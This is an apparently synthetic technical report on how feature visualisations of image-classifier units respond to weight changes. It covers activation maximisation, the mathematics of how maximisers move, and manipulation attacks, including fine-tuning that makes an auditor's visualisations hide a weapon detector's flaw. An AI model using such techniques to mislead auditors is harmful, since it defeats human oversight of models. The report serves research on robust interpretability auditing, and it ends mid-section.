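# How robust feature visualisations of neurons are to targeted changes in network weights

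## What feature visualisation is and how it depends on the weights

Feature visualisation is a technique for studying what the individual parts of an artificial neural network do. For a chosen part of a network that classifies photographs, a program synthesises a picture that makes that part as active as possible. A person then looks at the picture and concludes that the part detects, for example, fur or wheels. The technique dates from 2009 and belongs to interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks work. The picture depends on the network's weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone who can change the weights can change the picture. In the 2020s, researchers began to ask how far someone could deliberately change the picture while the network went on classifying photographs much as before.

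### Units, features and weights

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a photograph and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new set of numbers from the previous set, and the last layer produces one score for each class, such as "cat" or "airplane". A unit is one small component of a layer. It can be a single neuron, whose computation Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, write as

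$$u(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b).$$

Here $x$ is the neuron's input, $W$ holds its weights, $b$ is a constant called the bias, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. In a convolutional layer, where small filters of weights slide across the image, a unit is one channel, the output of one filter at all positions. Its activation can be the sum or the average over those positions.

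A unit deep in the network gets its input from the layers before it, so its activation depends on their weights as well as its own. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) therefore treats the activation as a function of two arguments, written here as $a(\theta, x)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and biases and $x$ for the input image. Training adjusts $\theta$ to suit a given set of images, while feature visualisation holds $\theta$ fixed and adjusts $x$.

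Single units are not always the best thing to interpret. In GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, found a unit that activates on two types of animal face and also on car bodies. Partly because of such mixtures, researchers now often study features instead. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, define a feature as $f(x) = v \cdot g(x)$, where $g(x)$ is the list of a layer's activations and $v$ is a direction in the space of such lists. If $v$ picks out one neuron, the feature is that neuron. Other choices of $v$ combine several neurons. *Probing the Probes* (2025) visualises directions that stand for concepts such as "building" or "horse", and *SALVE* (2025) visualises the features found by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-describes a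 layer's activations using features, only a few of which are active at a time. The visualisation method is the same in every case, so what follows about units applies to features too.

### Two ways of finding the most activating input

Activation maximisation is the search for the input that makes a unit's activation largest. A simple version runs every image in a dataset through the network, records the unit's activation on each, and selects those with the highest values, called the top-activating images. In their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) describe looking at the top nine as common practice. These images are real photographs, which is a considerable advantage, and one can also look further down the list to find what activates the unit only a little.

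But a photograph contains many things. If a unit is active on a picture of a bird on a branch, the picture alone does not show whether the bird or the branch activates it. Nguyen and colleagues add that the dataset may lack the most informative images, and that the top nine images may all be of one type when several types activate the unit. Erhan and colleagues noted that there is also no obvious rule for how many images to keep or how to combine them into one description.

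Their remedy was to drop the dataset and search among all possible images:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} a(\theta, x).$$

The condition $\|x\| = \rho$ fixes the overall size of the pixel values, so the search cannot raise the activation just by making them larger. The synthetic image the search produces is the feature visualisation.

The role of the weights is plainest in the first layer. Before any nonlinearity, a first-layer unit computes $w \cdot x + b$, and among images of size $\rho$ the maximum lies at $x^* = \rho\, w / \|w\|$. The picture is simply the unit's own filter, rescaled, so a change of the filter's pattern changes the picture in exactly the same way. Deeper units have no such formula. Even so, for a second-layer unit $v^\top \sigma(Wx)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped sigmoid function, the gradient (the direction in which the activation rises fastest) is

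$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial x} = v^\top\, \mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma(Wx)(1-\sigma(Wx))\big)\, W.$$

The weights of both layers enter into it, and they do so at every step of the search.

Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation has another advantage over ranking photographs, because it separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely tends to appear alongside the cause. However, Geirhos and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Borowski and colleagues that found synthetic images significantly less informative about a network's activations than natural ones.

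### Gradient ascent, step by step

The search begins with an image of random noise; Erhan and colleagues drew every pixel independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The program runs this image through the network and reads off the unit's activation. It then computes the gradient, which gives for every pixel the amount by which the activation would rise if that pixel's value rose slightly, and moves the whole image a small step that way:

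$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\, \frac{\partial a(\theta, x_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

The step size is $\epsilon$. The program repeats the update until the activation has nearly stopped rising, or for a set number of steps. Erhan and colleagues also rescaled the image after each step to the average size of the images in the dataset. The activation of a deep unit can have many peaks, so the method is guaranteed to reach only a local peak, an image for which no small change would increase the activation.

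For a unit in the last layer, the program can maximise either the class score or the probability that a function called the softmax computes from all the class scores. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, use the score because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

Without further precautions, the results are poor. Nguyen and colleagues show an image optimised for the "bell pepper" unit of CaffeNet, a version of the AlexNet classifier. The network classifies the image as a bell pepper, but to a person it looks like coloured static. Olah and colleagues attribute such noise partly to the operations that shrink the image between layers, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, though they say they do not fully understand it. They also think the noise is closely related to adversarial examples,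 images with small alterations that make a network misclassify them.

Much of the later research has therefore gone into regularisation, which means constraining the search to favour readable images. One approach subtracts a penalty $R(x)$ from the activation, for example on differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image slightly at each step. This removes noise but also discourages legitimate sharp edges. A much stronger approach searches only among images that a second, generative network can produce. The pictures are far more realistic, but Olah and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both acknowledge that it becomes unclear whether a detail comes from the network under study or from the generator.

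A milder remedy is to transform the image randomly before each update, by shifting, rescaling or rotating it slightly. A fine pattern that works only in exact alignment with the network's filters loses its effect when the image moves by a few pixels, but a shape such as an eye keeps its effect. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

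They combined this with a change of coordinates. Instead of pixel values, the program adjusts the image's Fourier coefficients, which describe the image as a sum of waves ranging from broad gradations to fine ripples. Olah and colleagues scaled the waves so that all frequencies carry equal energy, and this keeps the fine ripples from dominating the climb. Zhu and Cangelosi give the whole procedure in a few lines. The program starts from a random array of coefficients $z_0$; at each step it converts the array into an image, applies a random transformation $\tau$, and updates

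$$z_{i+1} = z_i + \eta\, \nabla_{z_i}\, a\big(\theta,\ \tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(z_i))\big),$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the conversion from waves to pixels and $\eta$ the step size. After 1,000 steps it converts the final array into the finished picture.

The new coordinates leave the peaks of the activation in place but, as Olah and colleagues point out, change which peak the optimisation reaches. The picture therefore depends on the path the optimisation takes as well as on where the peaks lie. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the coordinates only speed up the optimisation or also act as a regulariser.

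### From 2009 to present uses

The idea has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. Erhan and colleagues did the equivalent for small networks trained on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and on 12 by 12 patches of natural images. According to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Le and colleagues later used the method to picture whole classes, and *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) added regularisers that gave clearer results. Combining Fourier coordinates with random transformations allowed Olah and colleagues to publish pictures of every channel in GoogLeNet. Google Research's announcement of that work, *Feature Visualization* (2017), describes a progression through the layers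 from edges to textures, then to patterns and parts of objects. The 2017 method is still in use. *Probing the Probes* adopts it with little change, and Zhu and Cangelosi extend the approach to vision transformers, a newer type of network with almost no convolutional filters to picture.

Researchers use the pictures to study the brain and to debug networks. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) applies the method to a model that predicts brain-scan responses, to picture what different parts of the human visual cortex respond to. Nguyen and colleagues note that if a programming error swapped the colour channels of every training image, the mistake might not show up in the network's accuracy. But when they trained CaffeNet on such images, the visualisations came out in the wrong colours.

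Auditing is the use with most at stake. Nguyen and colleagues suggested building activation maximisation into the testbeds for AI applications, and Geirhos and colleagues cite a 2020 proposal by Brundage and colleagues to use feature visualisations as auditing tools. As an example, Bareeva and colleagues built a weapon detector and trained it to label assault rifles as harmless. An auditor might split the detector's activations into features, name each feature from its visualisation, and trace the detector's classifications back to the features that caused them. Before the visualisations are manipulated, the auditor would find a feature whose picture shows a rifle and which pushes the classification towards "non-weapon", revealing the flaw. The auditor needs that picture to identify the feature, which is why Bareeva and colleagues chose the feature as a target for manipulation.

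Geirhos and colleagues imagine a startup hiding its model's behaviour from a regulator, though they concede that they do not know whether such a scenario could become realistic. The auditor in their scenario relies on feature visualisations alone, which the method's proponents never recommended. Olah and colleagues, for example, wanted it combined with other tools. Still, an audit has to allow for a developer with something to hide, and visualisations are weak evidence if the developer can choose what they show.

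### Weights, settings and the random start

Three things determine the picture: the weights, the settings of the visualisation program, and the random noise from which the program starts.

The random noise that the optimisation starts from often affects the result least. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts for each unit and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern. Nguyen and colleagues later reported the same tendency and considered it a problem, because the visualisations may then show only one of the several types of image that activate a unit.

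Settings matter much more. When Nguyen and colleagues compared the results of seven methods, all for class units of CaffeNet, the pictures differed markedly in colour, smoothness and realism. Settings can also change what a person concludes about a unit. For one GoogLeNet unit, the standard picture looks like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When Olah and colleagues generated several deliberately different pictures for the same unit, some had no eyes, and the common element was the texture of fur.

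This report concerns what happens to a visualisation when only the weights change. Ordinary training changes the pictures constantly, and Nguyen and colleagues observed that the features of lower layers tend to settle before those of higher ones. A visualisation should depend on the weights. In the case of the swapped colours, the method was useful because different training had produced different weights, which led to different pictures. The problem arises when a weight change alters the picture but not the unit's behaviour on natural images, and Geirhos and colleagues base their formal definition of unreliability on that possibility.

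A manipulation attack is a deliberate attempt to cause this, though some attacks preserve only the network's accuracy, not the unit's activations. Geirhos and colleagues assume an attacker who can change the model at will but cannot control the visualisation program's settings or its random start. Bareeva and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the distribution the start is drawn from. This is a modest assumption because standard visualisation software is open source.

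### Adding units, editing weights and fine-tuning

An attacker can leave a network's trained weights unchanged and add units that take over when the input is a synthetic image. Both attacks by Geirhos and colleagues work this way. Adding units can be counted as a weight change, since the original network is equivalent to the enlarged one with the new connections set to zero, but it also changes the architecture. Bareeva and colleagues object that an auditor with access to the weights could easily notice the extra units, especially in a standard architecture.

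The attacker could instead edit only a few of the existing weights. The architecture would then pass inspection, and almost every weight would match the original.

Fine-tuning means training the finished network further towards a new objective, which typically changes many weights by a small amount each. Gradient Slingshots, the attack by Bareeva and colleagues, and ProxPulse, from *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack and colleagues, 2024), both use fine-tuning and add nothing to the architecture.

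The best-known attacks either add units or fine-tune the network. Bareeva and colleagues review the earlier attacks, and none of those they describe edits only a handful of existing weights. The phrase "changing a few weights" therefore describes only part of the evidence. It best fits the attacks that add units, which leave the old weights untouched, but even a single new unit can have many thousands of weights if its filter covers the whole image. For the most part, one has to infer from theory and these larger interventions how much a few edits to the existing weights would change a visualisation.

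## Why a small weight change can move the most activating input

How far the most activating input moves depends more on how the unit's activation varies with the image than on how many weights change. A linear unit is the easiest case to analyse exactly, and it shows how a visualisation can change almost completely while the unit's activations on natural images stay the same. When the activation has a flat peak or several peaks, the weight change can also be very small.

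### A linear unit

Take a unit that computes $w \cdot x$, without a bias or a ReLU, and consider only inputs of length one. As with the first-layer filters described earlier, the maximiser, meaning the input with the highest activation, is just the rescaled weight vector:

$$x^* = \frac{w}{\|w\|}.$$

As an illustration, suppose that inputs have three coordinates and that the third is zero in every natural input. Let the weights be $w = (1, 1, 0)$, which puts the maximiser at about $(0.71, 0.71, 0)$. Now change a single weight, so that $w' = (1, 1, 5)$. On a natural input $(x_1, x_2, 0)$ both sets of weights give $x_1 + x_2$, so no natural activation changes. The maximiser, however, becomes

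$$\frac{(1,1,5)}{\sqrt{27}} \approx (0.19,\ 0.19,\ 0.96).$$

The cosine of the angle between the old maximiser and the new one is $2/(\sqrt{2}\sqrt{27}) \approx 0.27$, so the maximiser turns by about 74 degrees. The new maximiser lies almost entirely along a coordinate that natural inputs never use.

Only one weight changed in this example, but it changed by 5, and the original weight vector has length 1.41. A change of $\delta$ in the third weight rotates the maximiser by $\arctan(\delta/\sqrt{2})$, which is about 4 degrees for $\delta = 0.1$. A weight change must therefore be comparable in size to the existing weights to replace the picture of a linear unit. The example still shows that the picture can change when activations on natural inputs do not.

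The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions. Let $S$ be the span of the natural inputs, that is, every input that a weighted sum of natural inputs can produce. If a weight change $n$ is perpendicular to $S$, then $n \cdot x = 0$ for every natural $x$, and therefore

$$(w + n) \cdot x = w \cdot x.$$

If $w$ lies in $S$, the maximiser turns by $\arctan(\|n\|/\|w\|)$, and as $\|n\|$ grows it approaches $n/\|n\|$, a direction unrelated to the natural inputs. For a unit deeper in the network, the activations of the previous layer take the place of $x$. A direction can then appear in the visualisation only if some image produces activations in that direction, and the earlier layers may make this impossible.

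Real inputs rarely have a component of exactly zero along a given direction, but a component close to zero is enough. A weight change $n$ produces a mean squared change of $n^\top C n$ in the natural activations, where $C$ is the average of $x x^\top$ over natural inputs. Suppose the third coordinate in the example had a root mean square of 0.01 instead of zero. Changing the third weight by 5 would then change natural activations by about 0.05, while the maximiser would still turn by 74 degrees.

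*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) applies the same principle to attribution maps, which mark the parts of an input that influenced its classification. One example is a bank's loan classifier whose inputs include an applicant's income and tax. Tax is always 40 per cent of income, so weights that respond only to departures from that ratio have no effect on any real applicant. For data that lie on a curved surface, Anders and colleagues prove that a smooth function on the surface can be extended to the whole surrounding space with any choice of smooth derivatives perpendicular to the surface. Training fixes the classifier's behaviour only along the surface, so if the surface has far fewer dimensions than the space, most directions remain undetermined.

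The theorem applies only partly to feature visualisation. It concerns derivatives at the data points, not the location of any maximum. It also guarantees only that a suitable function exists, and a network of fixed architecture might need a large weight change to compute that function, or might be unable to compute it at all. But visualisations can, if anything, be changed more freely than these derivatives, because the search for a maximum happens away from the data. Geirhos and colleagues point out that every image in an optimisation run, from the initial noise to the finished picture, is clearly distinguishable from natural images. A network can therefore behave differently along the whole search path without behaving differently on photographs.

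Activations can also change without moving the most activating input. For example, doubling all the weights of a linear unit doubles every activation but leaves that input the same. A change in activations is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in the visualisation.

### How a smooth peak moves

A linear unit has a maximiser only because the inputs have a fixed length. This is true of a wider class of units. DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, a review of methods for finding the stimulus that makes a biological neuron fire most, describe a theorem about layered networks. If no layer has more units than the one before it, the weight matrices are non-degenerate and every activation function is increasing, the response has no peak in the interior of the set of allowed stimuli. The best stimulus lies on the boundary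 of the set. (A ReLU is increasing only where its input is positive, and many image classifiers have layers that widen, so the theorem covers them only in part.)

To get a peak in the interior, one can subtract a penalty for implausible images, as many visualisation methods do. Write the objective as

$$F(\theta, x) = a(\theta, x) - R(x),$$

where $a$ is the activation, $\theta$ the weights and $R$ the penalty. At a smooth peak $x^*$ the gradient with respect to the image is zero, $F_x(\theta, x^*) = 0$. After a small weight change $d\theta$ the gradient must again be zero at the new peak $x^* + dx^*$. To first order this requires

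$$H\, dx^* + F_{x\theta}\, d\theta = 0, \qquad H = F_{xx}(\theta, x^*).$$

Here $F_{x\theta}\, d\theta$ is the change that the new weights produce in the gradient at the old peak, and $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the objective curves in each direction. If $H$ has an inverse, the peak moves by

$$dx^* = -H^{-1} F_{x\theta}\, d\theta.$$

Gould, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *On Differentiating Parameterized Argmin and Argmax Problems with Application to Bi-level Optimization*, state this formula for any problem in which the best value of one variable depends on another. The derivation uses standard implicit differentiation and is not specific to neural networks.

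The inverse in the formula makes flat peaks sensitive. In a direction where the objective has downward curvature $\kappa$, a gradient change of $g$ moves the peak by $g/\kappa$. For example, suppose the objective is $F = -\tfrac{\kappa}{2}x^2$, which peaks at zero, and new weights add the term $0.005x$. The peak then moves to exactly $0.005/\kappa$, which is 0.005 if the curvature is 1 and 0.5 if the curvature is 0.01. In the flatter case, the height of the peak rises by only $0.005^2/(2 \times 0.01) = 0.00125$. The maximum activation may therefore barely change even when the maximiser moves a long way.

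A strong penalty can make a visualisation more stable, but part of that stability comes from the penalty rather than the unit. In the one-dimensional example, adding $\tfrac{\mu}{2}x^2$ to the penalty raises the curvature from $\kappa$ to $\kappa + \mu$. With $\kappa = 0.01$ and $\mu = 0.09$, the same gradient change moves the peak by 0.05 instead of 0.5.

Gould and colleagues apply the formula to a problem very close to feature visualisation. They take a classifier with a single layer and a softmax and ask how the input with the highest probability of belonging to class $i$ depends on the weights. That input generally has no explicit formula, but its derivatives can still be calculated. Changing the bias of class $i$ alters the probability of the class on every input but does not move the maximiser, whereas changing the bias of another class $j$ generally does. An edit to one class can therefore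 change the picture of another. This would not happen in their single-layer classifier if the program maximised the class score instead of the probability, since the score of class $i$ does not depend on the other classes' weights.

The formula requires an invertible Hessian $H$, which some units do not have. DiMattina and Zhang distinguish a peak from a ridge, along which the response is constant and a continuum of stimuli are equally good. On an exact ridge, $H$ is singular, and even a tiny tilt can move the maximiser to the edge of the permitted set. Grüning and Barth (2021), in *Bio-inspired Min-Nets Improve the Performance and Robustness of Deep Networks*, point out that if a unit applies a ReLU to $w \cdot x$, adding anything perpendicular to $w$ to the input does not change the output. Their own network uses units that output the smaller of two filter responses, and these units respond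 less when the input moves away from the optimum within the plane of the two filters.

Some moves along a ridge don't matter to a person looking at the picture. When a convolutional channel's activation is summed over all positions, a pattern has nearly the same effect wherever it appears in the image. A weight change could move the pattern from left to right, which alters thousands of pixels but not what the picture shows. The implicit formula gives only the displacement in pixel values, so a large displacement could mean either that the pattern has shifted or that the subject has changed.

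A network made of ReLUs and other piecewise linear operations divides the space of images into regions and is linear within each one, so all the curvature in $H$ there comes from the penalty. A peak can also lie on the border between regions, where the objective has a kink and its second derivatives do not exist. Such a peak can be unusually stable. If the objective rises with slope 1 on one side of the border and falls with slope 1 on the other, a gradient change of 0.005 leaves the peak in place. The peak moves only if the border moves or the gradient change is large enough to reverse one of the slopes.

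The formula is a local approximation. On the sphere of length-one inputs, a similar derivation gives a displacement of $\|n\|/\|w\|$ for the linear unit. For $\delta = 0.1$ this is 0.07, which agrees with the turn of 4 degrees found above. For $\delta = 5$ the formula gives 3.5, which is impossible because no two points on that sphere are more than 2 apart.

### Jumps from one peak to another

When the activation has several peaks, the implicit formula gives the movement of each one separately. Gould and colleagues give the example $f(\theta, x) = \theta x^4 + 2\theta^2 x^3 - 12x^2$, written here in the notation used above. At $\theta = 1$ it has three stationary points, where the slope in $x$ is zero, at $x = 0$, $x \approx 1.81$ and $x \approx -3.31$. As $\theta$ increases, the first stays still, the second moves at a rate of about $-1.70$ and the third at about $0.20$. These rates are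 not enough to determine which point will be best after the change, and Gould and colleagues warn that care is needed for an algorithm to keep following the same solution.

Suppose a unit's activation has two peaks, one of height 1.00 and the other of height 0.98. If new weights raise the second by 3 per cent and leave the first alone, the second reaches 1.009 and becomes the higher. The most activating input (the global maximiser) then jumps from the first peak to the second, however far apart they are, even if neither peak moves. Any rise of more than about 2.04 per cent would have the same effect.

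Such jumps could visibly change a visualisation. The GoogLeNet unit that activates on animal faces and on car bodies may well have a separate peak for each. If so, a slight change in the peaks' relative heights could switch the global maximiser from a face to a car, although the unit would still activate on both.

A jump does require a close competitor, however, and it is possible to say how close. Let $\tilde F$ be the objective after the weight change, and suppose that it differs from $F$ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every permitted image. Let $x^*$ be the old global maximiser and $\tilde x$ the new one. Then

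$$F(\tilde x) \ \ge\ \tilde F(\tilde x) - \varepsilon \ \ge\ \tilde F(x^*) - \varepsilon \ \ge\ F(x^*) - 2\varepsilon.$$

The middle step holds because $\tilde x$ is the best input under the new weights. Its activation under the old weights must therefore have been within $2\varepsilon$ of the old maximum. In the illustration, the gap between the peaks is 0.02, so the jump could not have happened if the activation had changed by less than 0.01 at every input. This argument uses no derivatives, so it also holds for networks with kinks and for large weight changes.

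The argument needs $\varepsilon$ to limit the change in activation on every permitted image, including synthetic ones. An attack may leave the activations on all natural images unchanged but alter them greatly on synthetic ones, as the one-weight example did. Testing the network on photographs would then show no change, but it would not give an upper limit on $\varepsilon$ for all permitted images.

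### Where gradient ascent ends

Gradient ascent may reach only a local peak, so which peak the visualisation shows depends partly on the starting image. If the ascent is idealised as a continuous climb, the set of all starting images that lead to a given peak is called its basin. DiMattina and Zhang note that hill-climbing can also get stuck at a local maximum in experiments on neurons, and that genetic algorithms, which test many different stimuli at once and recombine the best, are more likely to avoid this.

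In the two-peak example, an optimiser that starts in the basin of the first peak may keep returning that peak after the second becomes higher. The visualisation is then more stable than the global maximiser. But the visualisation can also change even if the order of the peaks stays the same, because the boundary between their basins can move past the starting image.

A one-dimensional example is $F(x) = x^2/2 - x^4/4$, which has peaks at $-1$ and $1$ and a valley at $0$. Gradient ascent from $x = -0.004$ goes left and ends at $-1$. Adding $0.005x$ to the objective moves both peaks by only about $0.0025$, as the implicit formula predicts, but it also moves the bottom of the valley to about $-0.005$, which is to the left of the start. Gradient ascent now goes right and ends near $1$, about $2$ away from the previous result. Only starts between about $-0.005$ and $0$ switch peaks in this way,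 so a start drawn uniformly from the interval between $-1$ and $1$ has about a 1 in 400 chance of switching.

A step-by-step calculation shows how the two kinds of movement fit together. For an ascent with step size $\eta$, let $dx_t$ be the difference at step $t$ between the run on the new weights and the run on the old ones. Both begin from the same noise, so $dx_0 = 0$. For a small weight change,

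$$dx_{t+1} = (I + \eta H_t)\, dx_t + \eta\, g_t,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $H_t$ is the Hessian at the current image and $g_t$ is the change in the gradient there. Where the objective curves upwards, as it does near the bottom of a valley, the factor $I + \eta H_t$ magnifies the difference. With an upward curvature of 1 and a step size of 0.1, fifty steps magnify it about 117 times. Near a peak the curvature is downward. If the step size is small enough, the differences left over from earlier steps shrink and $dx_t$ settles at $-H^{-1}g$, which is the shift that the implicit formula gives.

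Gradient ascent may take many steps to reach the new peak. For a flat peak with curvature 0.01, a step size of 0.1 and the gradient change of 0.005 used earlier, the input has moved only about 0.32 of an eventual 0.5 after 1,000 steps. A visualisation made with a fixed number of steps may therefore understate how far the peak has moved.

How close ordinary runs come to the boundary between two basins has to be measured. Nguyen and colleagues found that different random starts often lead to similar pictures. Where they do, a small accidental weight change is unlikely to push a typical start into another basin. The similarity is weaker evidence of robustness to a deliberate change, because an attacker can try to reshape the surface along the usual paths. Later experiments tested how well this works.

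### A margin rule for top-activating images

Ranking the images in a dataset involves no optimisation or curvature, and it has a simple guarantee. Let $a_1 \ge a_2 \ge \dots \ge a_N$ be the unit's activations on the $N$ images, sorted from highest to lowest. If a weight change alters each image's activation by at most $\varepsilon$, and $a_k - a_{k+1} > 2\varepsilon$, then the set of the top $k$ images stays the same.

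To prove this, take any image $i$ from the old top $k$ and any image $j$ from outside it, and let $a_i'$ and $a_j'$ be their new activations. Then

$$a_i' \ \ge\ a_i - \varepsilon \ \ge\ a_k - \varepsilon \ >\ a_{k+1} + \varepsilon \ \ge\ a_j + \varepsilon \ \ge\ a_j'.$$

Every image in the old top $k$ still has a higher activation than every image outside it, though the order within the top $k$ may change. For example, suppose the ninth image has an activation of 8.0 and the tenth has 7.7. If every activation changes by less than 0.15, the same nine images stay at the top. With changes of exactly 0.15 the two images can tie, and with larger changes they can swap places.

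Whether the ranking changes depends on how unequal the changes in activation are across images. If every activation changes by an amount between $m$ and $M$, the same proof works whenever the gap is larger than $M - m$. Adding 100 to the activation on every image therefore leaves the ranking intact, even though $\varepsilon$ is large. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, multiplying all activations by the same positive number can violate it but still preserves the ranking.

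The rule holds for networks with kinks and for weight changes of any size, since it depends only on the activations before and after the change. But it covers only the images in the ranking, so a new dataset needs its own check. A large dataset may contain images with almost equal activations, and the gap at rank $k$ may then be too small for the rule to be useful.

A manipulation attack that changes the unit's activation on each dataset image by less than half the gap cannot replace its top-activating images, though it can still replace the synthetic visualisation. An attack that preserves only the network's accuracy may replace the top-activating images too, because later layers can compensate for changes in a hidden unit's activations.

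### Bounds on the change in activations

When both versions of the network are available, the easiest way to find $\varepsilon$ for a dataset is to run the dataset through each and compare the activations. Someone who knows only how much the weights may have changed needs a mathematical bound. For a change confined to one unit's incoming weights, the bound is short. If the previous layer's activations are $z$ and each weight changes by at most $r$, the weighted sum changes by at most

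$$r\,\|z\|_1 = r \sum_i |z_i|,$$

and a ReLU cannot increase that change. If the sum is never above 50 on the dataset and $r = 0.001$, no activation changes by more than 0.05, and a gap of 0.3 is then quite safe.

Changes to earlier layers pass through more layers. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) bounds how much the difference between two class scores can change when each weight in one layer changes by at most $r$. For the last layer the bound is $2r\|z\|_1$, twice the amount above because both scores can change. For an earlier layer, the bound is also multiplied by a factor for each later layer, based on the largest total weight attached to one of that layer's units, so it can become very large in a deep network. The single-unit bound is the one to use for the margin rule, which compares one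 unit's activations on two images rather than two scores on one image.

The looseness of such bounds can be extreme. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, cite an earlier bound for fully connected ReLU networks. The largest change in any single weight is multiplied by

$$(W\|x\|_\infty + 1)\, W L^2 R^{L-1},$$

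where $W$ is the width of the network, $L$ the number of layers, $\|x\|_\infty$ the largest input value and $R$ a limit on the size of each weight matrix. For a network with ten layers of width 1,000, inputs no larger than 1 and $R = 2$, the multiplier is about 51 billion. A change of one millionth in each weight would then permit the output to change by about 51,000, which is no guarantee at all in practice.

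Part of the problem is that different weights can give the same network. If one multiplies the weights into a ReLU unit by a positive number and divides the weights out of it by the same number, the output does not change, though the distance between the two sets of weights can be as large as one likes. Gonon and colleagues avoid this by comparing paths. For every route from an input or a hidden unit's bias to the output, they multiply the weights along the route and collect the products in a long list $\Phi(\theta)$. They prove that

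$$\|f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta'}(x)\|_1 \ \le\ \max(\|x\|_\infty, 1)\, \|\Phi(\theta) - \Phi(\theta')\|_1,$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the output of a network with weights $\theta$, provided that no weight changes sign. The result covers convolutional networks with pooling and skip connections, but not attention. To apply it to a hidden unit, one can treat that unit as the output and ignore the layers after it.

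In the one-weight example, the paths are the three weights and the lists differ by 5, so the bound allows the activation to change by up to 5 on any input of length one. The activation on $(0,0,1)$ changes by 5, so no smaller bound would hold for all such inputs. Activations on natural inputs did not change, however. A bound over all inputs is appropriate for limiting how far a synthetic maximiser can jump, but it can greatly overstate how much a ranking of photographs could change.

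Gonon and colleagues can compute the distance between the two lists exactly, with two quick passes through the network, when every weight either stays the same or moves towards zero, as happens when weights are removed to make a network smaller. But fine-tuning makes some weights larger and others smaller. The quick calculation then gives only a lower limit on the distance, which cannot serve as a guarantee, and the available upper limit grows with the network's width and depth.

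*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates a lower and an upper limit for each output of a network, given an interval for every weight and a range of inputs. Applied to one image at a time, this method could certify that the top $k$ images stay the same for any weights in those intervals, which is true if the lower limit for each of them is above the upper limit for every other image. Each image has its own limits instead of a common $\varepsilon$, so an image whose activation can hardly change does not need the same margin as one whose activation can change a lot.

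When an edit changes only a few weights, it helps to bound the output's sensitivity to each weight separately. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) derives such a bound for one specially constructed network with inputs between 0 and 1. The output changes by at most the sum of the weight changes, each multiplied by its own coefficient. The coefficient for a weight into a hidden unit is 2, so changing one such weight by 0.01 can change the output by no more than 0.02 on any input. By the argument about jumps, and with the penalty held fixed, the new global maximiser must already have scored within 0.04 of the old maximum. These works give no comparably tight coefficients for large trained networks, though *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) observes that networks are much more sensitive to weight changes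 in some directions than in others.

Even with a tight bound on the change in activations, the maximiser can move far if the peak is flat. If the weight change alters the objective by at most $\varepsilon$, and the objective falls away with curvature at least $\kappa$ in every direction, a new maximiser on the same peak can be up to $2\sqrt{\varepsilon/\kappa}$ from the old one. For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, that is 0.02 when the curvature is 1 and 0.2 when it is 0.01. *Bounds on Deep Neural Network Partial Derivatives with Respect to Parameters* (2025) bounds the derivatives of a layer's output with respect to the weights, including the second derivatives. The implicit formula also requires the curvature with respect to the image, which for a ReLU network depends largely on the penalty the visualisation program uses.

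## How the change in a visualisation is measured

Judging whether a visualisation is robust requires measuring how much the picture changed, how much of the network's behaviour stayed the same, and how large the weight change was. Retraining the whole network will change any picture, and a picture that stays the same after a weight change too small to affect anything is no evidence of robustness.

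### Two conditions for unreliability

Geirhos and colleagues call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualisation without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test data. They then give a formula as the more formal version:

$$\exists\, u, v:\quad m(u) = m(v) \ \text{ and }\ u \not\sim v.$$

Here $m(u)$ is the visualisation of unit $u$, and $u \sim v$ means that two units behave alike. The formula describes two units with equal pictures and different behaviour. A literal translation of the sentence would have different pictures and equal behaviour:

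$$\exists\, u, v:\quad m(u) \neq m(v) \ \text{ and }\ u \sim v.$$

Neither condition implies the other, as two artificial methods show. The first draws the same grey square for every unit. It is reliable according to the sentence because no weight change can alter the picture, but unreliable according to the formula because units that do different things get the same picture. The second prints each of a unit's own weights as a pixel. It is reliable according to the formula because units that respond differently to the same inputs must have different weights, and therefore different pictures. It is unreliable according to the sentence because the linear units with weights $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,1,5)$ described earlier behave alike on natural inputs but get different pictures.

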